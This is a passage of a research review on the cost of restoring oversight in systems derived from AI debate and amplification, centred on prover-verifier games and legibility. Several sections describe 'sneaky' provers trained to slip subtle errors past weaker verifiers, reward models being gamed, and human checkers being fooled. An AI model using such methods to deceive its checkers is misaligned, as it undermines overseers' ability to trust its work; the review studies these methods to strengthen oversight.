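# What it costs to restore oversight to systems descended from AI debate and amplification

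## What debate and amplification promised, and how the cost of restoring it is counted

Debate and iterated amplification are two proposals for supervising an AI system that is better at a task than the people in charge of it. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. Training an AI system requires a person or program that can tell good output from bad. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can say whether a photograph shows a cat, but no single person can reliably judge whether a better economic policy exists than the one proposed. Both proposals are meant to extend a weak overseer's judgement to tasks like that.

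Developers have since adopted many of the techniques from debate and amplification. Copies of a model argue with each other, models grade other models, and systems train on problems they set themselves. Developers use these techniques mostly to make models more capable, and have largely dropped the parts that let a weaker party supervise a stronger one. Restoring those parts reduces accuracy or requires more computation or time. How much depends on the technique and what it is compared with.

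### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the side that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's win is the other's loss, and the systems learn by self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself.

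"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This goes on until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to rule on the one line of argument the two sides pursued, rather than weigh every fact about beaches and temperatures.

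An example shows why checking one line can be enough. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, and the judge cannot count them. Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality.

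The general version comes from complexity theory. Let H(q, x₀, x₁, …) be the judge's verdict on question q after statements x₀, x₁, …. Alice wins if there is some x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is some x₂, and so on, that makes H come out in her favour. If H is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, a reasonable time), a single unopposed statement lets the judge decide questions in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check once found. A debate of polynomial length with perfect play lets the same judge decide questions in PSPACE, which covers any question a computer can settle in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since no trained network plays perfectly.

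Debate depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Debate's proposers call this an empirical claim. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether it holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Later theory addressed a different problem, the assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer earns more on average even when its own computation is limited. The judge in those protocols is still a formal procedure rather than a person who can get tired.

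The original evidence for debate was modest. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a small classifier as a judge that saw only four or six pixels of each image. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when they came from a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. A search algorithm chose the moves and the experimenters assigned the honest role, so the experiment showed that honesty had the advantage in this game but did not test whether training would produce honest players.

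One feature of the design bears on cost. After training, the system can simply give its answer, and nobody needs to run the debate.

### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a person, H, who cannot answer a hard question but can split it into useful subquestions. H gives each subquestion to a copy of the current model, X, and combines the answers. H and the copies together, written Amplify^H(X), should do a little better than X alone. X then trains to predict the answers Amplify^H(X) would give, which improves X and, in turn, the next Amplify^H(X).

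Waiting to see which of two designs for a public transit system works would take about ten years per data point. A person choosing between them can instead ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits again into construction, maintenance and how to weigh costs now against costs later. Copies of X answer these smaller questions, and the person decides how to combine the answers, which involves value judgements as well as facts. The process uses no outside score, and the goal exists only in how the person divides the work and recombines it.

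Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, using a hand-written program instead of a person to break up the questions. In one problem, the model had to find where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle, and the program split 2k repetitions into k followed by k more. The system learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than with training on the correct answers. Amplification took about twice the computation per question because the system has to generate its own training targets, but it needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say that none of this shows whether people can break up messy real-world tasks.

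### Three oversight properties

Irving and colleagues call debate and amplification approximately equivalent. Together, the two designs have three features that a weaker overseer relies on.

Debate depends on legibility, which is how well a weaker reader, human or model, can tell whether an output is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes legibility as reasoning that is clear and easy to check. A debate has to narrow to a point that a weak judge can settle. If it does, the judge can supervise work beyond their own ability.

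Amplification introduces process checks, in which the overseer carries out or approves individual steps instead of only grading the result. Ought (2022), a research organisation, illustrates the difference with an AI business adviser. A developer can train the adviser on business returns, so that it learns whatever looks good in hindsight, or train it to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. Process checks are meant to stop a system from gaming its own score. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that maximises reported user satisfaction and ends up maintaining fraudulent appearances. Even in the original design this protection is limited, because training discards the tree of subquestions and the finished model may solve the task in a completely different way. The overseer has therefore checked the steps behind the training signal, but not necessarily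 the model's own steps.

The honesty incentive comes from the zero-sum payoff. A debater gains by exposing the other side's lies, so if lies are easier to refute than to tell, telling the truth is the winning strategy. Neither side has to defend a lie, and both may argue for the same answer. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both sides for acting honestly but thought this made things worse, because nobody can define honesty in advance, so the two could collude on lies that sound consistent.

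### What the descendants dropped

Several later techniques share a structure with debate or amplification, whether or not their developers had the 2018 papers in mind. The closest in name is multi-agent debate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question, then read each other's answers and revise their own for a few rounds until they agreed. This method has no judge and no winner, so it loses both the legibility to a weak judge and the incentive to be honest. Du and colleagues note that the copies sometimes settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

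Using strong models as judges keeps a judge in the process, but the judge is no longer weak. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that studies of this kind do not establish that smaller judges are as reliable.

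Self-play has moved furthest from oversight. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to invent coding problems and solve them, and checks its answers by running code. The model gets no reward for posing a problem it always or never solves; otherwise its reward is one minus its success rate, which favours hard but solvable problems. Checking answers this way has a real advantage, because persuasive wording cannot make a wrong answer pass. But no weaker reader looks at the reasoning, nobody approves the steps, and no opponent gains by exposing an error. One model trained this way occasionally produced reasoning that alarmed its developers, who called it an "uh-oh moment".

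Another approach is to train a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, then use distillation, which trains a smaller or newer model on a stronger system's output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a first version, R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for correct final answers and formatting. The developers did not constrain the content of its chain of thought, the text the model writes before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek later tuned smaller models on about 800,000 samples selected with R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that these models did better than the small ones DeepSeek tried to train directly by reinforcement learning.

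Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) connects this recipe to amplification. Long reasoning makes a model stronger, distillation transfers the gain to a new model, and a developer can in principle repeat the cycle. The Go program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman play that way. But this recipe lacks the process check. Christiano and colleagues had named the absence of an external objective as the main difference between their method and AlphaGo Zero's, and DeepSeek put an external objective back. DeepSeek reports that learned reward models, including those that grade individual steps, can be gamed in large training runs, take a lot of computation to retrain and complicate the whole training process.

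### Counting the cost

Irving and colleagues recognized early that if a model needs more capacity to play the debate game than to know the answer, debate produces weaker systems and developers are less likely to use it. Such a loss is commonly called an alignment tax. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, defines the tax as what developers give up to make sure a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative, including money, developer time, computation and performance.

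Lumping these together hides a good deal. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separated performance, cost and date of arrival, and guessed that iterated amplification would do decently on date and less well on the other two. Jan Leike, in his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, made a similar division in December 2022, when he worked at OpenAI. His post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists these:

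- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it: researchers' time, computation, pay for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By late 2022 OpenAI could get a pretty good model in three.

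Leike also proposed a way to measure lost performance as extra computation. Lost performance matters to him because he expects customers to leave for a cheaper or better rival. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at inference (when it is answering questions) to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. If it always needs best-of-2, which means generating two answers and keeping the better one, the work doubles and the tax is 100%. If it needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 4 × 10%, or about 40%. Strictly, this should be 30%, because out of 100 tasks, 90 take one sample and 10 take four, which makes 130 samples instead of 100. The tax would be 40% if the four samples came on top of a failed first attempt.

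The conversion is useful, but it assumes that somebody can pick out the better answer, which a weak overseer may be unable to do. It also assumes that more computation helps, and Forethought observes that many ways of using extra inference computation seem to plateau. If the plateau is below the unaligned model's score, the tax has no finite value when measured in computation, and one can only report the lost accuracy.

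All of these figures also depend on a baseline, and three are in common use. The first is the same model trained only for correctness, which isolates the loss caused by oversight training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses this baseline to describe the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses by learning to be checkable as well as correct. The second is the strong model answering without a judge or protocol, which is probably the comparison a customer would make. The third is the weak overseer alone, which shows whether the oversight scheme adds anything to what the overseer could already do.

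The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a result. Compared with the judge alone, the six-pixel MNIST debate gained 29.5 points. Compared with a player who sees the whole image and reports the right digit, it lost 11.1. Both numbers are correct, but the second depends on the player reporting honestly, and debate exists because nobody can assume that. Sometimes a baseline isn't available. Christiano and colleagues could compare amplification with training on correct answers because their toy problems had correct answers, but the tasks they invented amplification for do not.

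A fair comparison also has to match computation. Du and colleagues reported that on arithmetic, three copies of a model debating scored 81.8%, against 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote of three, but the debaters also got to write again after reading each other's answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that debate among small models beat a single model by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks. Debate had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers, which takes about the same computation, and on one benchmark it lost to the vote by 2.3 points. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared voting and debate at 980 settings with matched budgets, and voting did at least as well in 93% of them. Most of debate's apparent benefit came from using more computation. An oversight measure that triples the computation should likewise be compared with an unsupervised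 model that gets three times as much.

A tax can also be negative, meaning the safety measure improves performance. LessWrong's wiki treats zero as the best case, but *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes that. In an example from Leike's post, people on average clearly preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The baseline was a raw pretrained model with no training to be helpful. That training made the first InstructGPT worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most, but not all, of the loss by mixing pretraining data back in.

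## Training a strong model to convince a weaker verifier

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first measured the legibility tax in July 2024, using grade-school mathematics. They trained a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check, and compared it with the same model trained only to get answers right. Kim and Lee read the results as showing that the model trained to write checkable solutions solved about 60% of the test problems, while the one trained only for correct answers solved about 80%.

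The model trained only for correctness shows why anyone would accept that loss. Kirchner and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, using a program that compared its final answer with the known one. Its solutions grew longer because it began solving each question several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Human contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution they were given was valid. They were slower and less accurate on this model's solutions than on those from the model before training. OpenAI's announcement, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

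### Completeness and soundness

The remedy adapts a game from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). In the original, a verifier answers yes-or-no questions and earns a reward for being right. A prover sends it a proof and earns a reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. With the right proof, the prover can convince a good verifier to answer yes whenever yes is correct, but no proof can convince it to answer yes when the correct answer is no.

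Kirchner and colleagues applied these two requirements to written solutions. Let π(x) be the prover's solution to a problem x, and let v(x, π(x)) be the verifier's score for that solution, from 0 to 1.

- Completeness: for every problem x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ from the same family of models and every problem x, if π′(x) is wrong, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

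Soundness is much harder to establish because it covers provers that nobody has trained yet. If it is limited to one family of models, the question becomes whether the verifier can trust models of a certain size, design and training. No neural network meets either condition exactly, so the researchers asked for a prover that is usually right and accepted, and a verifier that resists a limited set of attacks.

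Kim and Lee object to this definition of completeness because it requires the prover to be correct as well as convincing. A model can fail on some problems and still give easily checked solutions to others. The objection matters for the tax because a definition that combines the two goals leads to training that pursues both in the same piece of text. Kim and Lee's own version of the game separates the two goals.

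The theory behind the game offers limited reassurance. Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover responds as well as it can. Their proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which is not true of any trained network. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that equilibria of the 2021 game correspond to valid proof systems only under narrow assumptions. They also note that a prover that sends a single message can help only with problems in NP, a class that easily includes grade-school mathematics, whereas debate reaches PSPACE.

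### One round of training

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was typically pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation. They trained on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and 100,000 more problems that ChatGPT generated. The researchers split the problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same one.

Each round starts by training the verifier. The prover writes many solutions to each problem, and the researchers select equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. If V(x, z) is its score for solution z to problem x, training raises σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)) whenever z₁ is correct and z₂ is wrong, where σ converts any number into a probability. A small penalty keeps the scores centred on zero. In the first round, the wrong solutions are the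 prover's ordinary mistakes. Later rounds add solutions from earlier provers trained to deceive.

The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains. The prover is a single model that plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role, it explains a correct solution in detail. In the sneaky role, it has to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out. Reinforcement learning rewards it for playing its assigned role convincingly.

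Before the next round, both models return to their original weights. The only change is that the verifier's training data now includes the latest provers' solutions. A trick that worked in one round should fail in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how the flaws change from round to round. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculates that Shawna is 9, but then says that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to check them against the question to find the error.

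### The reward that worked best

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover. The one that worked best for legibility is called Signed Relative Convincingness. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and the verifier scores them. Subtracting the batch's average from each score V gives a relative score V′. The reward for each solution is then

R = c × r × V′ if V′ is above zero, and

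R = −1 otherwise.

Here c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and r is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. This made-up batch has an average score of 1:

| Solution | Correct? | V | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3 | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| B | No | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | Yes | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D | No | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

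In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores above average earns a reward equal to its score relative to the average. A wrong solution that scores above average loses that amount, so a more persuasive error gets a larger penalty. In the sneaky role, the wrong solution earns the reward and the correct one gets the penalty. Any solution that scores at or below the average gets −1 in either role, whether it is right or wrong.

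That flat penalty can punish a correct solution more than a wrong one. In the helpful role, C is correct but loses 1, twice as much as B, which is wrong. The penalty also applies to the less convincing solutions in a batch where every solution is correct. This departs from the researchers' theory, in which any solution that fits its role should earn more than any solution that doesn't. The researchers chose the rule deliberately, to put convincingness first, and found that it helped training converge. It probably caused some of the lost accuracy, though no experiment isolated its effect.

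An alternative reward put correctness first, giving the prover the verifier's score if the solution fitted its role and a constant −2 if it didn't. Training went worse under this rule, and the sneaky prover did not consistently need more steps to fool the verifier as the rounds went on. The researchers attribute this to the two roles drifting into different writing styles. A very small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout training, so a verifier could succeed by recognising the style and ignoring the mathematics. Under the Signed Relative Convincingness reward, the same kind of classifier did little better than chance by the last round.

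The remaining option dropped the roles and used the verifier's score as the only reward. This made the verifier somewhat more robust, but people judged the solutions no more accurately. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune every reward thoroughly, and they ran no human tests on the reward that put correctness first. A better-tuned version might keep more accuracy.

### What the training achieved

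The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, but according to OpenAI it gained half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correctness. If their final accuracies were 60% and 80%, the starting model must have been at about 40%. The helpful prover would then have ended up wrong on 40% of problems, twice as often as the other model.

The main human study used 75 contractors, who made 15,983 judgements. They had no calculator or scratch paper, saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model, and never learned whether they had judged correctly. The researchers dropped four contractors whose results were no better than chance. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end they did as well on these as on the starting model's solutions, but no better. Giving up the 20 points therefore preserved the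 model's original legibility while its accuracy rose.

The verifier also became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers, separate from the helpful one, to attack verifiers from different rounds. These provers generally needed more training steps to find a weakness in later verifiers. Later verifiers were also better at picking a correct solution from a set in which half were wrong.

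The sneaky prover also got better at hiding its errors. GPT-4 rated the average portion of its wrong solutions as increasingly sound, while the worst portion still scored very low, so the flaws had become confined to one place. Contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds. The sneaky and helpful provers are the same network with different prompts, so a developer that released the helpful prover would be releasing a network that was also trained to deceive.

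### How weak the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues tried verifiers whose pretraining compute ranged from one ten-thousandth of the prover's to the same amount. Training went similarly for verifiers with between one thousandth and about one sixtieth of the prover's compute.

With the verifier at one ten-thousandth, training was unstable, and the resulting prover was weak and hard to read. Its answer to the question about Shawna's father repeatedly offers to define useful concepts and notations, then adds up amounts that are not in the problem and concludes that he paid $385. A verifier this limited may be unable to check the work, in which case the prover learns nothing from trying to convince it.

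When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were not very legible, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a similar verifier. Training also puts little pressure on a prover to simplify its work for an equally capable verifier. Neither failure is conclusive, because the researchers tuned the training mixture only for a verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute.

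Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, none of the three attacks beat a verifier of relative size 1/100 within 8,000 training steps. Two of them could still beat a verifier of relative size 1/1,000 until round 4.

These ratios probably don't carry over to other models. Kim and Lee used a prover with 7 billion parameters. A verifier with 1.5 billion worked, but in a preliminary test, one with 0.5 billion, a fourteenth of the prover's size, brought little visible improvement in legibility. Parameter count is not the same as pretraining computation, but the result suggests that a verifier needs a certain level of ability, whatever the size of the prover.

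*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 15 models that checked one another's answers without special training. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were steadily better at checking them. On hard problems, the benefit appeared only above a threshold, and on easy ones extra ability made little difference. Stronger models also made errors that were harder to detect. If that holds under prover-verifier training, the smallest workable verifier will have to grow as provers improve, and the people it stands in for cannot be scaled up in this way.

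### The tax in extra samples

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures lost performance by the extra inference computation needed to recover it. Suppose the checkable prover has a 60% chance of solving any problem, its attempts are independent, and a perfect selector picks a correct solution whenever there is one. Two attempts both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so best-of-2 succeeds 84% of the time. This exceeds the 80% to be recovered and takes twice the computation, so the tax is about 100%.

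A perfect selector could achieve the same result with a lower tax. It would trigger a second attempt only when the first failed, which happens on 40% of problems, so the average would be 1.4 attempts per problem, a tax of 40%. Neither figure includes the cost of running the selector.

Real attempts are not independent, because some problems are harder than others. Kirchner and colleagues drew 128 solutions per problem, and in each round the solutions to about a third of the problems were either all correct or all wrong. Suppose the prover always solves 20% of problems, never solves 13%, and has a 60% chance on each of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 60%, but two attempts now reach only 76%. Passing 80% takes a third attempt, which doubles the tax to 200%. If the prover never solved any of the problems with all-correct or all-wrong solutions, its accuracy could not exceed 67% with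 any number of attempts.

Other models show the same effect. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small Llama model solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 solutions per problem and found many problems, including some in GSM8K, that the model rarely solved. Extra attempts eventually produce a correct answer to these problems, but choosing the most common answer tends to miss it.

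The selector makes mistakes as well. Iyengar gives a formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects each solution, where the system submits one of the accepted solutions at random. Let p be the chance that a solution is correct, τ the share of correct solutions the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong ones it accepts. If p, τ and f are the same for every problem, the chance of submitting a correct solution after N attempts is

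S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = a + f(1 − p).

As N grows, S approaches a/s, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and more attempts cannot raise it above that. For a prover that is correct 60% of the time to reach 80%, the verifier must accept wrong solutions at less than three-eighths the rate at which it accepts correct ones.

A verifier can easily miss that mark. Iyengar reports that a pool of eight language-model judges accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones on a set of competition problems. At those rates, a prover with 60% accuracy could never get past about 73%, and no finite amount of computation would make up for the tax. A verifier trained for several rounds against this prover should do better on easier problems, but Kirchner and colleagues do not give the acceptance rates needed to confirm that. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024),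 in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same kind of ceiling in programming, where incomplete tests pass some faulty code. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

A customer could also give the correctness-only model a second attempt. If its errors were independent and a selector always picked a correct solution when there was one, it would reach 96%, still 12 points ahead of the checkable prover. But that comparison assumes the selector works equally well on both models, and people struggled to judge the correctness-only model's solutions. If legibility makes good solutions easier to pick out, that offsets some of the accuracy lost in training for it, but nobody has measured how much.

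### How reliable the 20-point figure is

Kirchner and colleagues think their measurement may overstate the tax, because the prover had to solve the problem and explain it to a weak reader in the same text. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to write up the result, an idea Kim and Lee later developed. Kim and Lee also suspect that the prover lost accuracy because it could not reason before starting its proof.

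The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The researchers suggest this could be because the same network was also trained to deceive. Using separate provers might avoid the problem but would require training two large models.

The choice of baseline is also a problem, because the correctness-only model became less legible as its training went on. Stopping early would have produced a less accurate model that was easier to check. Contractors judged its solutions at only two points, after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. An earlier version might have matched the checkable prover on both accuracy and legibility, in which case training with the game would have had no benefit. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped earlier, but say they know of no principled way to choose when.

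Some of the human evidence is weaker than that from the main study. The finding that contractors caught fewer sneaky solutions in later rounds comes from a pilot with 10 people, who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain the decline. Practice could not, because it should have made them better at spotting flaws. The same pilot produced the human results for the verifier as large as the prover and for the reward based on the verifier's score alone.

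These results came from one easy dataset with fairly standardised solutions, and the starting model had already seen some of the training problems. Kim and Lee found a much wider gap when they ran their own version of the game. Their model started at 9.6% accuracy and reached 57.0% when trained for correctness, but only 22.3% when trained to be checkable. The checkable model therefore kept about a quarter of the gain from correctness training, while OpenAI's kept half. With independent errors and a perfect selector, it would need four attempts to match the correctness-only model, a tax of 300%. Kim and Lee used models from other families, Llama 2 and Qwen2, and changed several parts of the training, including the learning algorithm and the prover's reward. They also gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, and stopped after round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful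 prover's scores. Their experiment is not a close replication, but it shows that the tax can be far larger than 20 points.

Comparisons of newer models suggest that accuracy and legibility do conflict, but only loosely. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models part of a reasoning model's working and tested whether they could finish the problem. Across 12 reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to produce slightly less useful working (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was among the four most accurate. These models differ in many ways besides legibility, so the correlation does not measure the tax. Working that helps a weaker model is also not quite the same as working it can check, though Roytburg and colleagues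 found some link between the two in mathematics and logic.

### Development costs

Besides lowering accuracy, checkability training takes longer and costs more than training for correctness. The researchers tested verifiers from five rounds, and each round required training a new verifier and a new prover. The correctness-only model needed a single run. If the runs were equally long, the five rounds took five times as much reinforcement learning on the large model, plus the verifier training. A developer can't run the rounds in parallel, because each verifier learns from the previous prover's solutions.

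Splitting the problems between the two models also leaves each with only half of them to learn from. Kirchner and colleagues enlarged their dataset partly so that training wouldn't run short of examples. Human labour was a smaller cost because contractors only evaluated the results. At 45 seconds each, the judgements in the main study add up to at most 200 hours.

The training also depends on ground-truth labels, which are the known correct answers to the problems. These add little to the cost for a developer already training a model on such problems, since the correctness-only model needs them too. The adversarial part of the method can require further checks. *SPC* (2025) trains a model to insert wrong steps into solutions so that a critic can learn to spot them. To confirm that a step is wrong, another model completes the solution many times from both the original step and the altered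 one. *SPC* uses the pair of steps only if the original leads to a correct answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does.

The bigger difficulty is that debate and amplification were meant for tasks where nobody has the answers. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where ground truth is too hard or expensive to collect. They hope a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers would stay legible on others, but they had only one dataset and could not test this.

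## Ways to keep accuracy while writing for a weaker reader

The prover in OpenAI's game has to solve a problem and convince a weak verifier in the same piece of text, which lowers its accuracy. Researchers have since tried two ways to avoid this loss. Kim and Lee had one model solve the problem and another write the checkable version. This kept almost all of the accuracy, but they did not measure whether people found the result easier to check. The other method, tandem training, makes a strong model share the writing with a weaker one, so it succeeds only if the weaker model can continue its work. Tandem training lowered accuracy by several points in its first test on language models and by almost none in a later one.

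### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee call their method a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first train a solver by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, then keep it fixed. Next they train a translator, which reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for a small verifier to check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong.

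As in OpenAI's game, one network plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the faithful role, the translator argues for the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it writes a convincing solution with a wrong answer. Kim and Lee give it the correct answer so that it can avoid that answer without solving the problem. The verifier reads both kinds of translation and learns to predict which have correct answers.

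Training ran for eight rounds. In each round, a new translator trained against the latest verifier, and a new verifier then trained on translations from every round so far. Translations from each round counted twice as much as those from the round before.

The theorem behind the method uses the same kind of equilibrium as OpenAI's, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first. The game is at equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier fully accepts its translations of correct answers, and the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. The proof first shows that the verifier makes no mistakes at equilibrium on the translations it sees, because a perfect verifier is possible. If some other wrong solution could fool the verifier, the sneaky translator would do better by switching to it. A faithful translator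 that had changed the solver's answer would also do better by restoring it.

The theorem allows the solver to be wrong, even on 40% of problems, as long as the verifier rejects those answers. Like the proof for OpenAI's game, the theorem puts no limit on what the players can compute, so it does not guarantee anything about trained networks.

### When the solver is wrong

If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, just as the sneaky one does. In theory this is harmless because the verifier rejects the argument. But real verifiers make mistakes, so Kim and Lee adjusted the reward.

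The translator writes four versions of each solution. The training program rescales the verifier's scores for them to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A faithful translation that scores above average earns its relative score if the solver was right and loses that amount if the solver was wrong. A translation at or below the average gets −2, and so does any translation that changes the answer. If the four scores are evenly spaced, the rewards are:

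| Relative score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | +1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.45 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

The rule reverses the sign for persuasive defences of wrong answers, but the flat penalty partly undermines this. With only four translations, no relative score can exceed about 1.73, so a persuasive defence of a wrong answer always loses less than an unpersuasive one. The translation that loses least is only slightly more convincing than average. A translator that notices and corrects the solver's mistake gets −2.

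The verifier is therefore the main protection against wrong answers, but Kim and Lee do not report how often the final verifier accepts them. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems.

### Whether the tax disappears

On 1,024 test problems, the solver and translator together scored 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

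The translator can keep the solver's accuracy by doing little more than copying, because the prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Kim and Lee did no human study, so it is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. They report that the sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier became more robust. They also found that the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured.

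One of their own examples suggests that shorter translations can be harder to check. People borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The untrained translator calculates that 3 × 42 = 126 and then that 42 + 126 = 168. By round 8, the faithful translator gives only the first calculation and then writes "Answer: 168". The round-8 sneaky translator gives the same calculation and answers 126. The correct solution leaves out the addition that would justify its answer.

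The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven. The translator had a complete solution to work from, while the ordinary prover could not reason before starting its proof, which Kim and Lee suspect lowered its accuracy. A fairer baseline would give that prover a scratchpad that the verifier doesn't see. If the scratchpad recovered most of the lost accuracy, a separate translator might be unnecessary.

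The solver and translator were also small, old models. Both started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, released in 2023, and the problems were grade-school arithmetic. Explaining a difficult proof to a weak reader may take much of the ability needed to find it, and this experiment doesn't show how strong a translator would have to be.

### What the second text costs

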